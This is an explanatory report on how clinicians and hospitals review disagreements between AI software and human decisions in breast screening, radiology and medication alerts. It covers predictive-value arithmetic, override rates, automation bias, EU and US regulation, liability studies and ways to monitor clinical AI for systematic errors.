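# Human review of AI-flagged disagreements in clinical care

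## What a flagged disagreement is and who reviews it

A flagged disagreement is a case that software marks for a person to look at again because the software's output conflicts with a clinician's decision. Hospitals and screening programmes use software to check prescriptions, read scans and warn when a patient's condition seems to be worsening, and many of these systems flag such conflicts. The term also covers two human readings that do not match, because breast screening programmes send those for review as well.

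In German breast screening, for example, a radiologist may record the four X-ray images of a woman's breasts as normal when AI software has rated them highly suspicious. The radiologist learns of the AI's rating only after entering the normal result, when an alert marks the suspicious region and prompts a second look. The radiologist then accepts or rejects the suggestion. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied this arrangement, called a safety-net alert, at 12 sites.

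The design follows a proposal by Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*. Their software labelled an examination normal if it scored below a lower threshold, triggered the safety net if it scored above an upper one, and left the rest to the radiologist. Radiologists in a clinic can reject the AI's rating, but Leibig and colleagues tested the design on past examinations and assumed that radiologists would accept every confident rating, so their simulation had no disagreements to settle.

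### Where disagreements arise

Some alerts contradict an order that a clinician is about to place. *Development and initial implementation of electronic clinical decision supports* describes one from hospitals in Alberta, Canada. If a prescriber orders a drug that may reduce kidney function for a patient who has just had a kidney injury, a warning interrupts the order. The prescriber has to acknowledge the warning but can still override it and complete the order. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) examined software at a large Seoul hospital that shows a line of text beside the order without interrupting the physician, who does not have to respond. An alert can also contradict a plan, as when software warns that a patient is deteriorating but the ward team considers the patient stable.

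In all these cases the first reviewer is the treating clinician, whose own decision the alert flagged. Pharmacists, nurses and other physicians often review the records later to judge whether an override was appropriate. According to the systematic review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, these reviewers write criteria for each type of alert and check the prescriber's stated reason against guidelines and the patient's chart.

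In radiology, the disagreement is between two readings of the same image, and it can appear before or after the radiologist signs the report. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studies software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. When the software detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and shows an orange alert with a heat map over the suspect area. The radiologist settles any disagreement alone, by writing the report.

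Other systems compare the two readings after the report is written, and the number of disagreements a hospital has to review depends heavily on what it counts as one. *Cross-Check QA* (Chekmeyan, Baccei and Garwood, 2023) flagged a scan only if the report was negative, the AI result was positive, and the AI result had not been opened. Among more than 111,000 CT scans, 46 met all three conditions and went to manual review, which confirmed 26 missed diagnoses. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* used looser conditions, and its software found discrepancies in 5,289 of 25,104 chest X-rays. An external radiologist reviewed them all and identified 47 with clinically relevant findings missing from the report. Some reports were flagged only because the radiologist had written "known extensive disease" instead of listing each finding. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest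 CT* counted any difference in the presence, number, size or location of nodules, and 546 of 650 scans qualified. The radiologist who adjudicated them sided with the original report in all but two.

Researchers or hospital staff can also track disagreement as a rate over thousands of patients. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists, who rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged in the first year and 12% by the second. Within a hospital, quality or informatics staff do this tracking. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring at the Mayo Clinic, where IT staff receive automatic emails about technical failures, a development team checks usage and failures every week, and a steering committee requires a yearly review of each algorithm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls the correction of single outputs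 real-time oversight and the monitoring of a system's aggregate behaviour systemic oversight. The two need different people with access to different information. A radiologist has one patient's images, while the informatics team has the counts but often no view on any particular patient.

### Double reading and arbitration

Breast screening had a formal procedure for disagreements between readers before it used AI. In double reading, two readers examine every mammogram and each decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* describes this as the European standard, with a third reader when the first two disagree, whereas one reader is the norm in the United States. The review that settles a disagreement is called arbitration.

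Local rules differ on who arbitrates and which cases qualify. In Britain the readers may be radiologists, breast clinicians or specially qualified radiographers. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) compared two London centres. One arbitrated only the cases on which the readers disagreed, and the other arbitrated every case that one or both readers wanted to recall. With two human readers, 3.9% of women's mammograms went to arbitration under the first rule and 11.3% under the second. In the study, as in the clinic, pairs of readers arbitrated by consensus. German sites hold a consensus conference whenever at least one reader finds a case suspicious. Both original readers and a head radiologist attend, and the woman returns for tests only if the suspicion remains after they discuss the case.

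Arbitration exists mainly to spare healthy women a recall. Robinson and Johnston (2024), in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*, followed 815 women whose readers had disagreed at one unit in Northern Ireland. The consensus meetings recalled 312 of them, of whom 40 had cancer, and returned the other 503 to routine screening. But arbitration also dismisses some cancers that one reader had flagged. In the human readings that Warren and colleagues analysed, recalling every woman flagged by either reader would have brought back 8.7% of women without cancer and 55.7% of those with it. Arbitration cut these figures to 3.5% and 48.0%. The cancer count included cancers found up to 39 months later.

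A disagreement can appear only if the two readings are independent. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* reports that second readers who can see the first reader's decision appear to copy some of the recalls. The two readings then match, the case skips arbitration, and the woman comes back for tests that a panel might have judged unnecessary. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) studied five British services in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, and at four of them the second reader could see the first reader's decision.

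Who reviews a disagreement depends on where the AI enters this procedure. Warren and colleagues replaced the second reader with AI, so its disagreements with the remaining human reader went to the arbitrators. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading*, Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023) kept both human readers and added the AI afterwards to flag cases for a further arbitration. With the German safety-net alert, the radiologist who has just called the case normal decides whether to reconsider. Colleagues discuss the images only if that radiologist accepts the alert or the other reader has independently found something, so the radiologist who rejects an alert may be the only person to review it.

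### How many flags are right

Three measures describe how well a test or a reader distinguishes people who have a condition from people who don't. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who are flagged. Specificity is the share of people without the condition who are not flagged. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition. A reviewer facing an alert needs this last figure, which can be low even when the other two are high.

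Suppose that 6 of 1,000 women have breast cancer, close to the 6.2 per 1,000 that Eisemann and colleagues recorded, and that the AI has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

- Of the 6 women with cancer, it flags 90%, or about 5.
- Of the 994 women without cancer, it wrongly flags 5%, or about 50.
- Of the roughly 55 flags, 5 are right. The positive predictive value is about 10%.

The general formula, with prevalence standing for the share of people who have the condition, is:

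positive predictive value = (prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ [prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)]

Kelly and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 91.3% and a specificity of 94.1% for Google's mammography software, which gives a positive predictive value of just under 9% at the German cancer rate. That sensitivity counts only the cancers that screening found at the time. When they included cancers found during 39 months of follow-up, sensitivity fell to 54.1%. Sensitivities from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies counted cancers in the same way.

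Most flags in the worked example are false because the condition is rare. If 200 of every 1,000 patients had it, the same software would produce 180 true flags and 40 false ones, so about four in five flags would be correct. In screening, catching all 6 cancers would raise the positive predictive value only to about 11%. Raising specificity from 95% to 98% would raise it to 21%, more than double the current value.

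Cancer is even rarer among flagged disagreements than among all AI flags, because the reader has already recalled most of the cancers that the AI flags. Leibig and colleagues reported a sensitivity of about 86% and a specificity of about 93% for a single radiologist. If the radiologist's errors were unrelated to the AI's, fewer than 1 of the 5 true flags in the example would remain in dispute, compared with about 46 of the 50 false ones, so roughly one disputed flag in sixty would be a cancer. This estimate is rough because images that are difficult for the radiologist tend to be difficult for the AI too, which makes their errors related. But it shows why a safety net needs a strict threshold. The German safety net selected 1.5% of examinations, or 15 per 1,000, compared with 55 per 1,000 in the example.

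The radiology systems that compare readings after the report show the same spread in positive predictive value, measured here as the share of flags that identified a missed finding. It was 57% for the 46 flags in the study by Chekmeyan and colleagues and 0.9% for the 5,289 chest X-ray flags.

### The four outcomes of a review

The AI may be right or wrong, and the reviewer may follow it or override it, which gives four possible outcomes. Park and colleagues sorted 382 medication alerts from the Seoul emergency department into these four outcomes. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse judged from the patients' records whether each alert was relevant and whether the prescriber had responded appropriately. The software used fixed rules rather than machine learning, but the same four outcomes apply to both kinds of system.

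| | Clinician followed the alert | Clinician overrode the alert |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert was right** | 13 (3.4%): the alert did its job | 15 (3.9%): a useful warning lost |
| **Alert was wrong** | 8 (2.1%): the alert led the clinician astray | 340 (89%): a justified override |

The panel could not decide the remaining 6 cases. In the other 382, the physicians overrode 355 alerts (93%), and 340 of those overrides were justified. But only 28 alerts were relevant, and the physicians overrode 15 of them, more than half. The panel found the physicians' responses appropriate in 353 of the 382 cases. A physician who dismissed every alert unread would have done about as well, because 354 of the alerts were not relevant.

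A lower override rate can accompany worse decisions. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that prescribers overrode 78% of kidney-related alerts, and that reviewers judged only 85 of 289 sampled overrides appropriate. The override rate counts both the good and bad decisions in the right-hand column of the table, so it can't show whether prescribers were careless or used good judgement until somebody establishes how many of the alerts were right.

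It is difficult to judge whether the AI or the clinician was right. The Seoul reviewers agreed only moderately on whether an alert was relevant and less well on whether the response was appropriate. They had also deliberately chosen drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode, so their percentages do not describe all alerts. In breast screening, women recalled by the panel have tests that can confirm or exclude cancer, but when a reader rejects the AI's suspicion and nobody recalls the woman, the answer may come only years later, if a cancer appears.

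### Single errors and systematic model errors

Each of the four outcomes describes one case. An AI can miss one unusual tumour but still perform as expected on the next thousand women, and a second reader may well catch the miss. A systematic model error recurs across cases that share a particular site, device, patient group or period.

Kelly and colleagues found a likely instance within a single manufacturer's range. The AI recalled 10.9% of women on images from a newer model of mammography machine, against 6.3% on images from an older model. An arbitrator who opened a flagged mammogram from the newer machine would see an ordinary doubtful case and could not tell whether the AI would also have flagged an image of the same woman from the older one. The pattern appears only when someone compares recall rates by machine, and differences between the two groups of women could also contribute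 to the gap.

The cause may also be hard to see. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which an AI began recalling about four times as many cases after an upgrade to the image-processing software. The upgrade had changed the sharpness of the images so slightly that people could hardly see it. Resetting the AI's threshold brought recalls back to normal. The audit itself covered 498 British mammography systems and found between two and seven versions of the workstation software in use on each model of machine, so such changes have many chances to occur.

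At the Mayo Clinic, an algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck kept failing to produce any output. The imaging specialists who had to do the work by hand reported many of the failures, but each report "appeared unique", Cook and colleagues write, and staff did not see the pattern. At the yearly review, the team compared successful runs with failed ones and found that the failures clustered on a new type of CT scanner. A closer comparison pointed to the very large, thinly sliced images the scanner often produced, rather than the scanner itself. These failures were at least easy to notice, whereas a model that starts to miss cancers triggers fewer safety-net alerts, and reviewers who see only flagged cases get no sign of the problem.

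A disagreement rate makes such comparisons practical, because software can calculate it continuously and trigger an investigation when it crosses a threshold the hospital set in advance. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes this for AI "judges", models that grade the output of other clinical AI systems. Clinicians would check a random sample of cases, and staff would track how often the clinicians disagreed with the judge. A rise might mean that the judge had changed, but a change in the clinical system or in the mix of patients could also cause one.

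A fall in disagreement is no easier to interpret. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer two explanations for the drop in rejected clots from 30% to 12%. The radiologists may have learned when the software was right, or they may have developed automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without checking it oneself. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) reports the same ambiguity in a simulation at two NHS trusts, where readers at one trust agreed with the AI more often as the sessions went on. The researchers could not tell well-founded trust from automation bias because they had no independent record of what the X-rays showed.

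## Three views on who should catch the errors

A hospital that cannot tell well-founded trust from automation bias still has to decide who will catch the AI's errors. Professional societies and lawmakers mostly rely on the clinician who reviews each case. Researchers who study how people work with automation doubt that anyone can watch a reliable machine closely for long. Some radiologists and AI researchers want software to detect the errors and people to investigate them.

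### The case for clinician review

Reviewers often have information about the patient that the software lacks. An arbitrator can compare a flagged mammogram with the woman's earlier ones, and a shadow that has not changed in six years is less worrying than a new one. A physician who overrides a warning about a drug's risk to the kidneys may know that the patient has no alternative and that the ward will test kidney function every day.

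Fleishon and Haffty made this argument for the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) in a 2020 letter to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). AuntMinnie's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* reports that they thought software working without a physician would have to use the available context and notice secondary findings, such as a lung nodule on a scan ordered for another reason. They wrote that nothing could yet replace "human interpretation with independent medical judgment".

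AI has improved greatly since that letter, but the argument does not depend on poor software. *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, an essay in AuntMinnieEurope by a teacher of radiologists, accepts that an algorithm will very likely read the mammogram, but says that "someone will still have to decide, case by case and woman by woman," whether the reading is correct. The essay calls this more demanding than the old job, because the radiologist has to know where the model came from, how it fails in the local population and how it affects the radiologist's own perception.

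Reviewers also filter out false alarms. Without a reviewer, the roughly 50 wrong flags per 1,000 women in the earlier worked example would all become recalls. The London arbitrators spared many healthy women a recall, but they also dismissed some cancers.

Finally, a clinician can answer for a decision. A patient can ask the radiologist for an explanation, and a court or licensing board can hold them to a professional standard. Gaube and colleagues note that people in many fields see human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard, but warn that badly designed oversight can give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". An overseer needs enough understanding to see that something is wrong and enough control to change it. The British arbitrator who cannot tell that the AI recalls more women on one type of machine has control over the single case but lacks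 that understanding.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of effective oversight. At the lowest level, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. At the next, the person detects inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. At the highest, the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. A hospital that relies on clinicians to catch errors needs at least the second level, for unflagged errors as well as flagged ones.

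### European rules on human oversight

The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text of the provision on oversight, obliges the provider, usually the manufacturer, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to:

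- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect anomalies in its operation
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop the system safely.

The article lists what overseers must be able to do but sets no minimum share of errors they must catch. It requires two people to confirm a match made by remote biometric identification, with some exceptions, but has no such rule for medical images. Screening programmes therefore still decide whether two people read each mammogram.

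*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the act for focusing on providers' responsibility to enable awareness of automation bias, or over-reliance on AI, without adequately addressing design and context as causes. For instance, a manufacturer that prints a warning in the manual still cannot give a radiologist more time per scan.

Hospitals have their own duties as deployers, the act's word for organisations that use an AI system. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system's operation and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. The act therefore requires more than a clinician checking one case at a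 time, but hospitals may organise their own staff and resources for the work.

Article 4 covers AI literacy, the knowledge staff need to use AI sensibly. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, softened this duty, so providers and deployers must now take measures that support AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

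The same law postponed the rules on high-risk systems. For medical devices, the dates are now as follows.

| Provision | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4, AI literacy | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025, with the softer wording in force since 27 July 2026 |
| Article 14, design for human oversight | Providers | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 26, assigned overseers and monitoring | Deployers | 2 August 2028 |

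Articles 14 and 26 apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, which the act lists by use in a separate annex. As of December 2026, the literacy rule is the only one of the three that binds hospitals. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists the quality management standard for high-risk AI as finished and the rest as still in development.

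Some medical systems may be exempt from some of these duties even after 2028. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law gives equal or better protection, and it may then limit Article 14, but not Article 26, for those products. The new rules will apply to a system already on the market in August 2028 only if its design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

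### American rules on decision-support software

US law uses the reviewer for a different purpose, which is to decide whether software needs regulation as a medical device in the first place. In 2016 Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four criteria. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's commentary, sets them out:

1. The software does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic devices.
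2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

Under the fourth criterion, the clinician's check replaces the regulator's. If a warning includes the drug's risk to the kidneys and the patient's latest test results, the prescriber can judge it without trusting the software.

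The FDA revised its reading of these criteria on 6 January 2026, and the current version, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), replaced that revision on 29 January. Under this nonbinding guidance, software that reads mammograms or looks for clots on CT scans fails the first criterion, so it counts as a device however easily a radiologist can check it. Medication alerts have a better chance of exemption, and JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* lists safety alerts among the functions that may qualify. Software that warns that a patient is deteriorating is likely to count as a device, because the FDA's examples of regulated software include recommendations that need an immediate response, such as one within 24 hours.

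Time pressure matters because of automation bias. According to the National Law Review, the FDA now considers the urgency of the decision and the software's level of automation when it judges whether a clinician can independently review the basis for the software's recommendation. The agency therefore accepts the reviewer as a safeguard mainly where the reviewer has time to check. The law firm Cooley finds the evidence for the FDA's concern thin. It points out that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their practice, and that the FDA cites a single article, published in 2004 by an aerospace institute.

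In 2022 the FDA expected exempt software to offer more than one recommendation, but the January revision also relaxed this demand. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) reports that the agency now does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation where only one option is "clinically appropriate", a phrase the agency does not define. The change makes independent review more important, because a clinician who sees only one option has to think of the alternatives unaided.

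### Liability for overriding an AI

If clinicians are responsible for the final decision, courts have to judge whether a clinician's review was good enough. Few such cases reach a public verdict, so Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues put the question to mock jurors in a study published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the experiment.

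The researchers asked 282 people to read about an invented malpractice case. A patient arrived at an emergency department with signs of a stroke and had a CT scan to rule out bleeding in the brain. The AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleed. The treating physician then gave the patient a clot-dissolving drug, which worsened the bleeding and caused permanent brain damage.

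The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of two versions. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing about the AI's flag. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and again after seeing the flag. The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion in both.

AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that after a single reading, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) after two readings. The rate of findings against the radiologist was about 41% higher after a single reading. The rate after two readings was close to what the team had found in earlier scenarios without AI.

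The study did not examine the jurors' reasons. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may see two readings as careful judgement and one as passive deference to the machine. But the radiologist rejected the AI's finding in both versions, so deference is an odd explanation. Jurors may have thought that one reading was too little effort after a warning. It is also unknown whether a second reading would protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality too.

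The result gives hospitals a reason to have radiologists form an opinion before they see the AI's. That order also keeps the two readings independent. But the experiment measured blame, not accuracy, and the extra reading takes time.

Liability can also weaken the review it is supposed to enforce. In the team's earlier experiments, jurors blamed a radiologist less for an error when the AI had made the same one. Baird, a co-author, fears that radiologists will stop disagreeing with AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". A radiologist who accepts a false AI flag for legal protection sends a healthy patient for more tests. Jurors in the earlier work were more lenient when they knew how often the AI was wrong, so sharing that information with them is one possible remedy.

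### Why people may be poor monitors

In an issue brief on AI, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) says that clinicians, who used to produce diagnoses and letters themselves, now increasingly accept, reject or revise what an AI has produced. Each clinician "becomes the final filter". This arrangement relies on people reviewing effectively and consistently, which AHRQ calls "an assumption that does not always hold true".

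The doubt is much older than medical AI. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, argued that engineers automate a process because a machine controls it better than a person, then ask a person to check that the machine is working properly. The operator has little to do for long periods, and laboratory work had shown that people cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. The operator also loses the skills needed to handle a breakdown. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

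In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments of the following decades. They explained over-reliance mainly by attention. People doing several tasks at once shift their attention away from the automated one, especially if the automation has been reliable. This leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation. Parasuraman and Manzey found both kinds of error in experts and novices, and concluded that simple practice and instructions do not prevent them.

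AHRQ applies this research to clinicians. It uses the term complacency for poor monitoring of an automated system and warns that clinicians may become less vigilant if a model rarely makes mistakes. Automation bias grows under time pressure and heavy workloads. Hospitals often buy AI to relieve those pressures, and clinicians may review its output less carefully to get that benefit. The brief adds that a plausible AI suggestion can stop a clinician from considering rarer diagnoses, and that clinicians may scrutinize an output less when it confirms what they already suspect.

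Some simple arithmetic shows why this matters even when the AI improves. The number of errors that reach patients is:

errors reaching patients = outputs × error rate × (1 − share of errors that reviewers catch)

Suppose an AI is wrong in 40 of 1,000 cases and reviewers catch 75% of the errors, so that 10 reach patients. A new version is wrong in only 20 cases. If reviewers still catch 75%, 5 errors reach patients. If they trust the new version more and catch only 50%, the number is 10 again. When the AI's error rate halves, the share of errors that reviewers miss has to double to cancel the whole benefit. A smaller loss of vigilance still leaves patients better off, so whether the new version helps them depends on how strong the automation bias is.

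Errors are harder to catch when they are rare. In the earlier screening example, the AI called about 945 of every 1,000 mammograms normal, and those contain on average 0.6 of a cancer. A reader who checks only the AI's normal results would therefore look at nearly 1,600 of them for each missed cancer.

As the title indicates, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter argued in *The Limits of Clinician Vigilance as an AI Safety Bulwark* (*JAMA*, 2024) that hospitals should not depend on clinicians' vigilance as the main defence against AI errors. Experiments with deliberately wrong AI advice give them some support. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one in which readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% on cancers that the AI had missed.

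AHRQ also worries about the long-term effect on clinicians' skills. A radiologist who always reads with AI may lose the ability, or the confidence, to read without it. People remember information better when they produce it themselves, so a clinician whose notes come from software may recall less about the patient. Both effects would leave a reviewer with less independent knowledge for checking the AI's output.

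This research may not fully apply to medicine, because much of it comes from cockpits, control rooms and laboratory simulations in which people watched a machine work. A radiologist who reads a scan before seeing the AI's result is doing the task rather than watching a machine do it. Screening readers also looked for rare cancers long before they had AI, and they found many of them. The case against relying on vigilance is therefore strongest where clinicians see the AI's answer first or read only what it has selected, and weaker where they record their own reading beforehand.

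### Software that detects and people who investigate

Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna, observed in a *Radiology* editorial accompanying the mammography experiment that experienced radiologists had handled the AI's false alarms well but missed cancers when it gave no warning. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes her conclusion that radiologists used to an AI that performs well may overlook a change after a software update to the AI or the mammography machine. She thinks the most reliable solution is probably "regular evaluation of the diagnostic performance" of each AI on a separate dataset that represents the institution's own patients.

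In practice, a hospital would collect mammograms from its own patients whose outcomes it knows. It would run the AI on them at regular intervals and after every update, and compare the results with the previous ones. This would show whether sensitivity had fallen or recalls had risen without relying on anyone to notice during a busy reading session, and staff could then look for the cause.

Such a test needs many cancers. With 100, a measured sensitivity of 90% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 6 percentage points. At the German cancer rate, a site has to screen about 16,000 women to find that many. Testing the software on the same images before and after an update gives a more precise comparison, because only the software has changed. But a test on old images cannot detect a problem with new ones. For example, a test on images stored before the image-processing upgrade described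 in the British audit could have missed the jump in recalls. A hospital therefore has to keep adding recent mammograms, whose outcomes it may not know for years.

A test of the software alone also leaves out the person who uses it. Abbasi and Giess, radiologists in Boston, argued in a second editorial on the same experiment that evaluation should cover the whole diagnostic system. An AI could pass Clauser's test every month while the readers using it became more dependent on it.

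#### Routing by confidence

Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands asked which mammograms need a human reader at all. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes their method. The AI gives each examination a probability of cancer and a separate estimate of how uncertain that probability is. The second number is necessary, Verboom explains, because neural networks tend to be overconfident. The examination then takes one of three routes:

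- If the AI is certain and the probability is below a threshold, the result is normal and no radiologist reads the images.
- If the AI is certain and the probability is above the threshold, the woman returns for further tests.
- If the AI is uncertain, two radiologists read the images as usual.

To measure uncertainty, the team used the entropy of the average score for the most suspicious region. For a yes-or-no prediction with probability *p*, the standard definition is:

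entropy = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

It is 0 when *p* is 0% or 100%, about 0.29 when *p* is 5%, and reaches its maximum of 1 when *p* is 50%.

The team used 41,469 past examinations of 15,522 women from the Dutch screening programme in Utrecht. They set the thresholds on half of the women and tested the method on the other half. The AI was certain about 38% of examinations, so radiologists would have had to read only 62%. The rates of recall and cancer detection hardly changed. Per 1,000 examinations, there were 23.6 recalls, compared with 23.9 under double reading, and 6.6 cancers detected, compared with 6.7.

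The AI was also more accurate on the cases it was certain about. Its area under the curve, the probability that it scores a random cancer higher than a random healthy case, was 0.96 for these and 0.87 for the rest. Cancer was about as common among the certain cases as among the uncertain ones, so the certain cases were not just the obviously healthy women. Of the cancers that screening had found, the AI would have confidently classified one as healthy. Two radiologists had disagreed about that woman's mammogram, and she had returned for tests only because of arbitration.

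In this arrangement radiologists spend their time where the AI is weakest, and they no longer have to watch for errors in the cases it handles alone. But no radiologist would see a mistake the AI made with confidence. The AI alone would make about 19% of the recalls. Verboom notes that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and suggests that radiologists could review the AI's recalls as well as the uncertain cases. The results come from past examinations at a single screening unit between 2003 and 2018, and Verboom wants a prospective trial. A new scanner could cause the AI to make errors without making it uncertain, so a programme using this method would still need regular tests of the kind Clauser recommends.

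#### Separate roles

Pranav Rajpurkar, a computer scientist at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, made a broader proposal in *Beyond Assistance*, published in *Radiology* in 2025. Most hospitals use AI as an assistant, so the radiologist works on the same task as the software and has to weigh its answer. Rajpurkar and Topol would separate the tasks. The AI could do preparatory work, such as summarising the patient's history, before the radiologist reads the scan. Or the radiologist could read the scan first and the AI could then draft the report. The department could also divide the cases, with the AI reading some alone, radiologists reading others, and the two sharing the rest. Verboom's method is one way to divide the cases.

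Clear roles would prevent some automation bias, because a radiologist who never sees an AI's diagnosis cannot copy it. Somebody would still have to check the AI's summaries and drafts, decide which cases it may read alone, and notice if that decision stops being safe. Gaube and colleagues would assign part of this work to a compliance officer, who could order a model to be retrained in response to patients' reports. Automated checks also end by alerting a person. If a hospital sets the alert thresholds too tightly, the staff who investigate will face the same stream of false alarms as the clinicians they were meant to relieve.

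### The questions of fact

The disagreement comes down to six questions that evidence can answer.

1. **Do clinicians respond to the alerts that deserve a response?** Clinician review fails at the first step if they do not. Automated checks depend on the answer too, since their warnings also need a reader.
2. **Do reviewers settle flagged disagreements correctly?** If the extra context is as valuable as its defenders believe, reviewers should dismiss the false flags and keep most of the true ones. If fear of liability or trust in the AI drives their decisions, they will accept too many.
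3. **Do clinicians notice a wrong AI answer that nothing flags?** Here the predictions differ most. Defenders of clinician review expect independent judgement to expose the error, whereas Parasuraman and Manzey's account predicts that people will miss more of them as the AI becomes more reliable.
4. **Do people or automated thresholds find systematic model errors?** Clauser's proposal assumes that a regular test will reveal a change that radiologists overlook. It would lose much of its appeal if attentive staff usually noticed first, or if the tests produced mostly false alarms.
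5. **Does training make reviewers better at catching errors?** The European rules on literacy and competence presuppose that it can help. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that instructions do not prevent automation bias.
6. **How much staff time do the reviews take?** A second reading may protect both patient and radiologist, but a department has to find the hours for it. Confidence-based routing promises to save reading time, while local testing adds work for the people who collect the cases and investigate the results.

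## Whether clinicians respond to alerts, and why they stop

Clinicians override most of the medication alerts they receive. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of warnings that two drugs may interact, 25 of which reported how often clinicians accepted or overrode the warnings. The pooled override rate was 79.8%, and rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

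That rate does not measure how many useful warnings clinicians ignored. Estimates of how many overrides were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, and only five of the 44 studies measured what happened to patients. The reasons prescribers entered are of little help, because a prescriber can select a common one, "Will monitor", after careful thought or without reading the alert.

Researchers in the Boston area also had reviewers check a sample of overrides against patients' charts. Fierce Healthcare's *Alert fatigue, overrides remain a safety threat* reports that the study's 1,718 outpatient prescribers received 157,483 alerts and overrode 82,889 of them, or 53%. The reviewers judged 53% of the 600 sampled overrides appropriate. If the sample was typical, the prescribers wrongly dismissed about 39,000 alerts, a quarter of the total. They accepted about 75,000. Even if all of those were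 right, the prescribers responded to only about two-thirds of the alerts that deserved a response.

Types of alert differ widely in ways the averages don't show. The Boston prescribers overrode allergy and kidney-function warnings equally often, but nearly all the allergy overrides were appropriate and few of the kidney ones were. An allergy override can be safe if, for instance, the patient has already taken the drug without a reaction. Hospital studies have had similar results. In a three-year study at a 793-bed teaching hospital, led by Karen Nanji, reviewers found only 2.2% of the overrides of kidney-related alerts appropriate, according to Becker's Hospital Review. AHRQ PSNet (2019), the agency's patient-safety site, summarises an analysis of more than 150,000 allergy warnings in one health system.

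| Alerts | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Boston outpatients, all types | 53% | 53% |
| Boston outpatients, allergies | 77% | 92% |
| Boston outpatients, kidney function | 78% | 12% |
| Teaching hospital, all types studied | 73% | about 60% |
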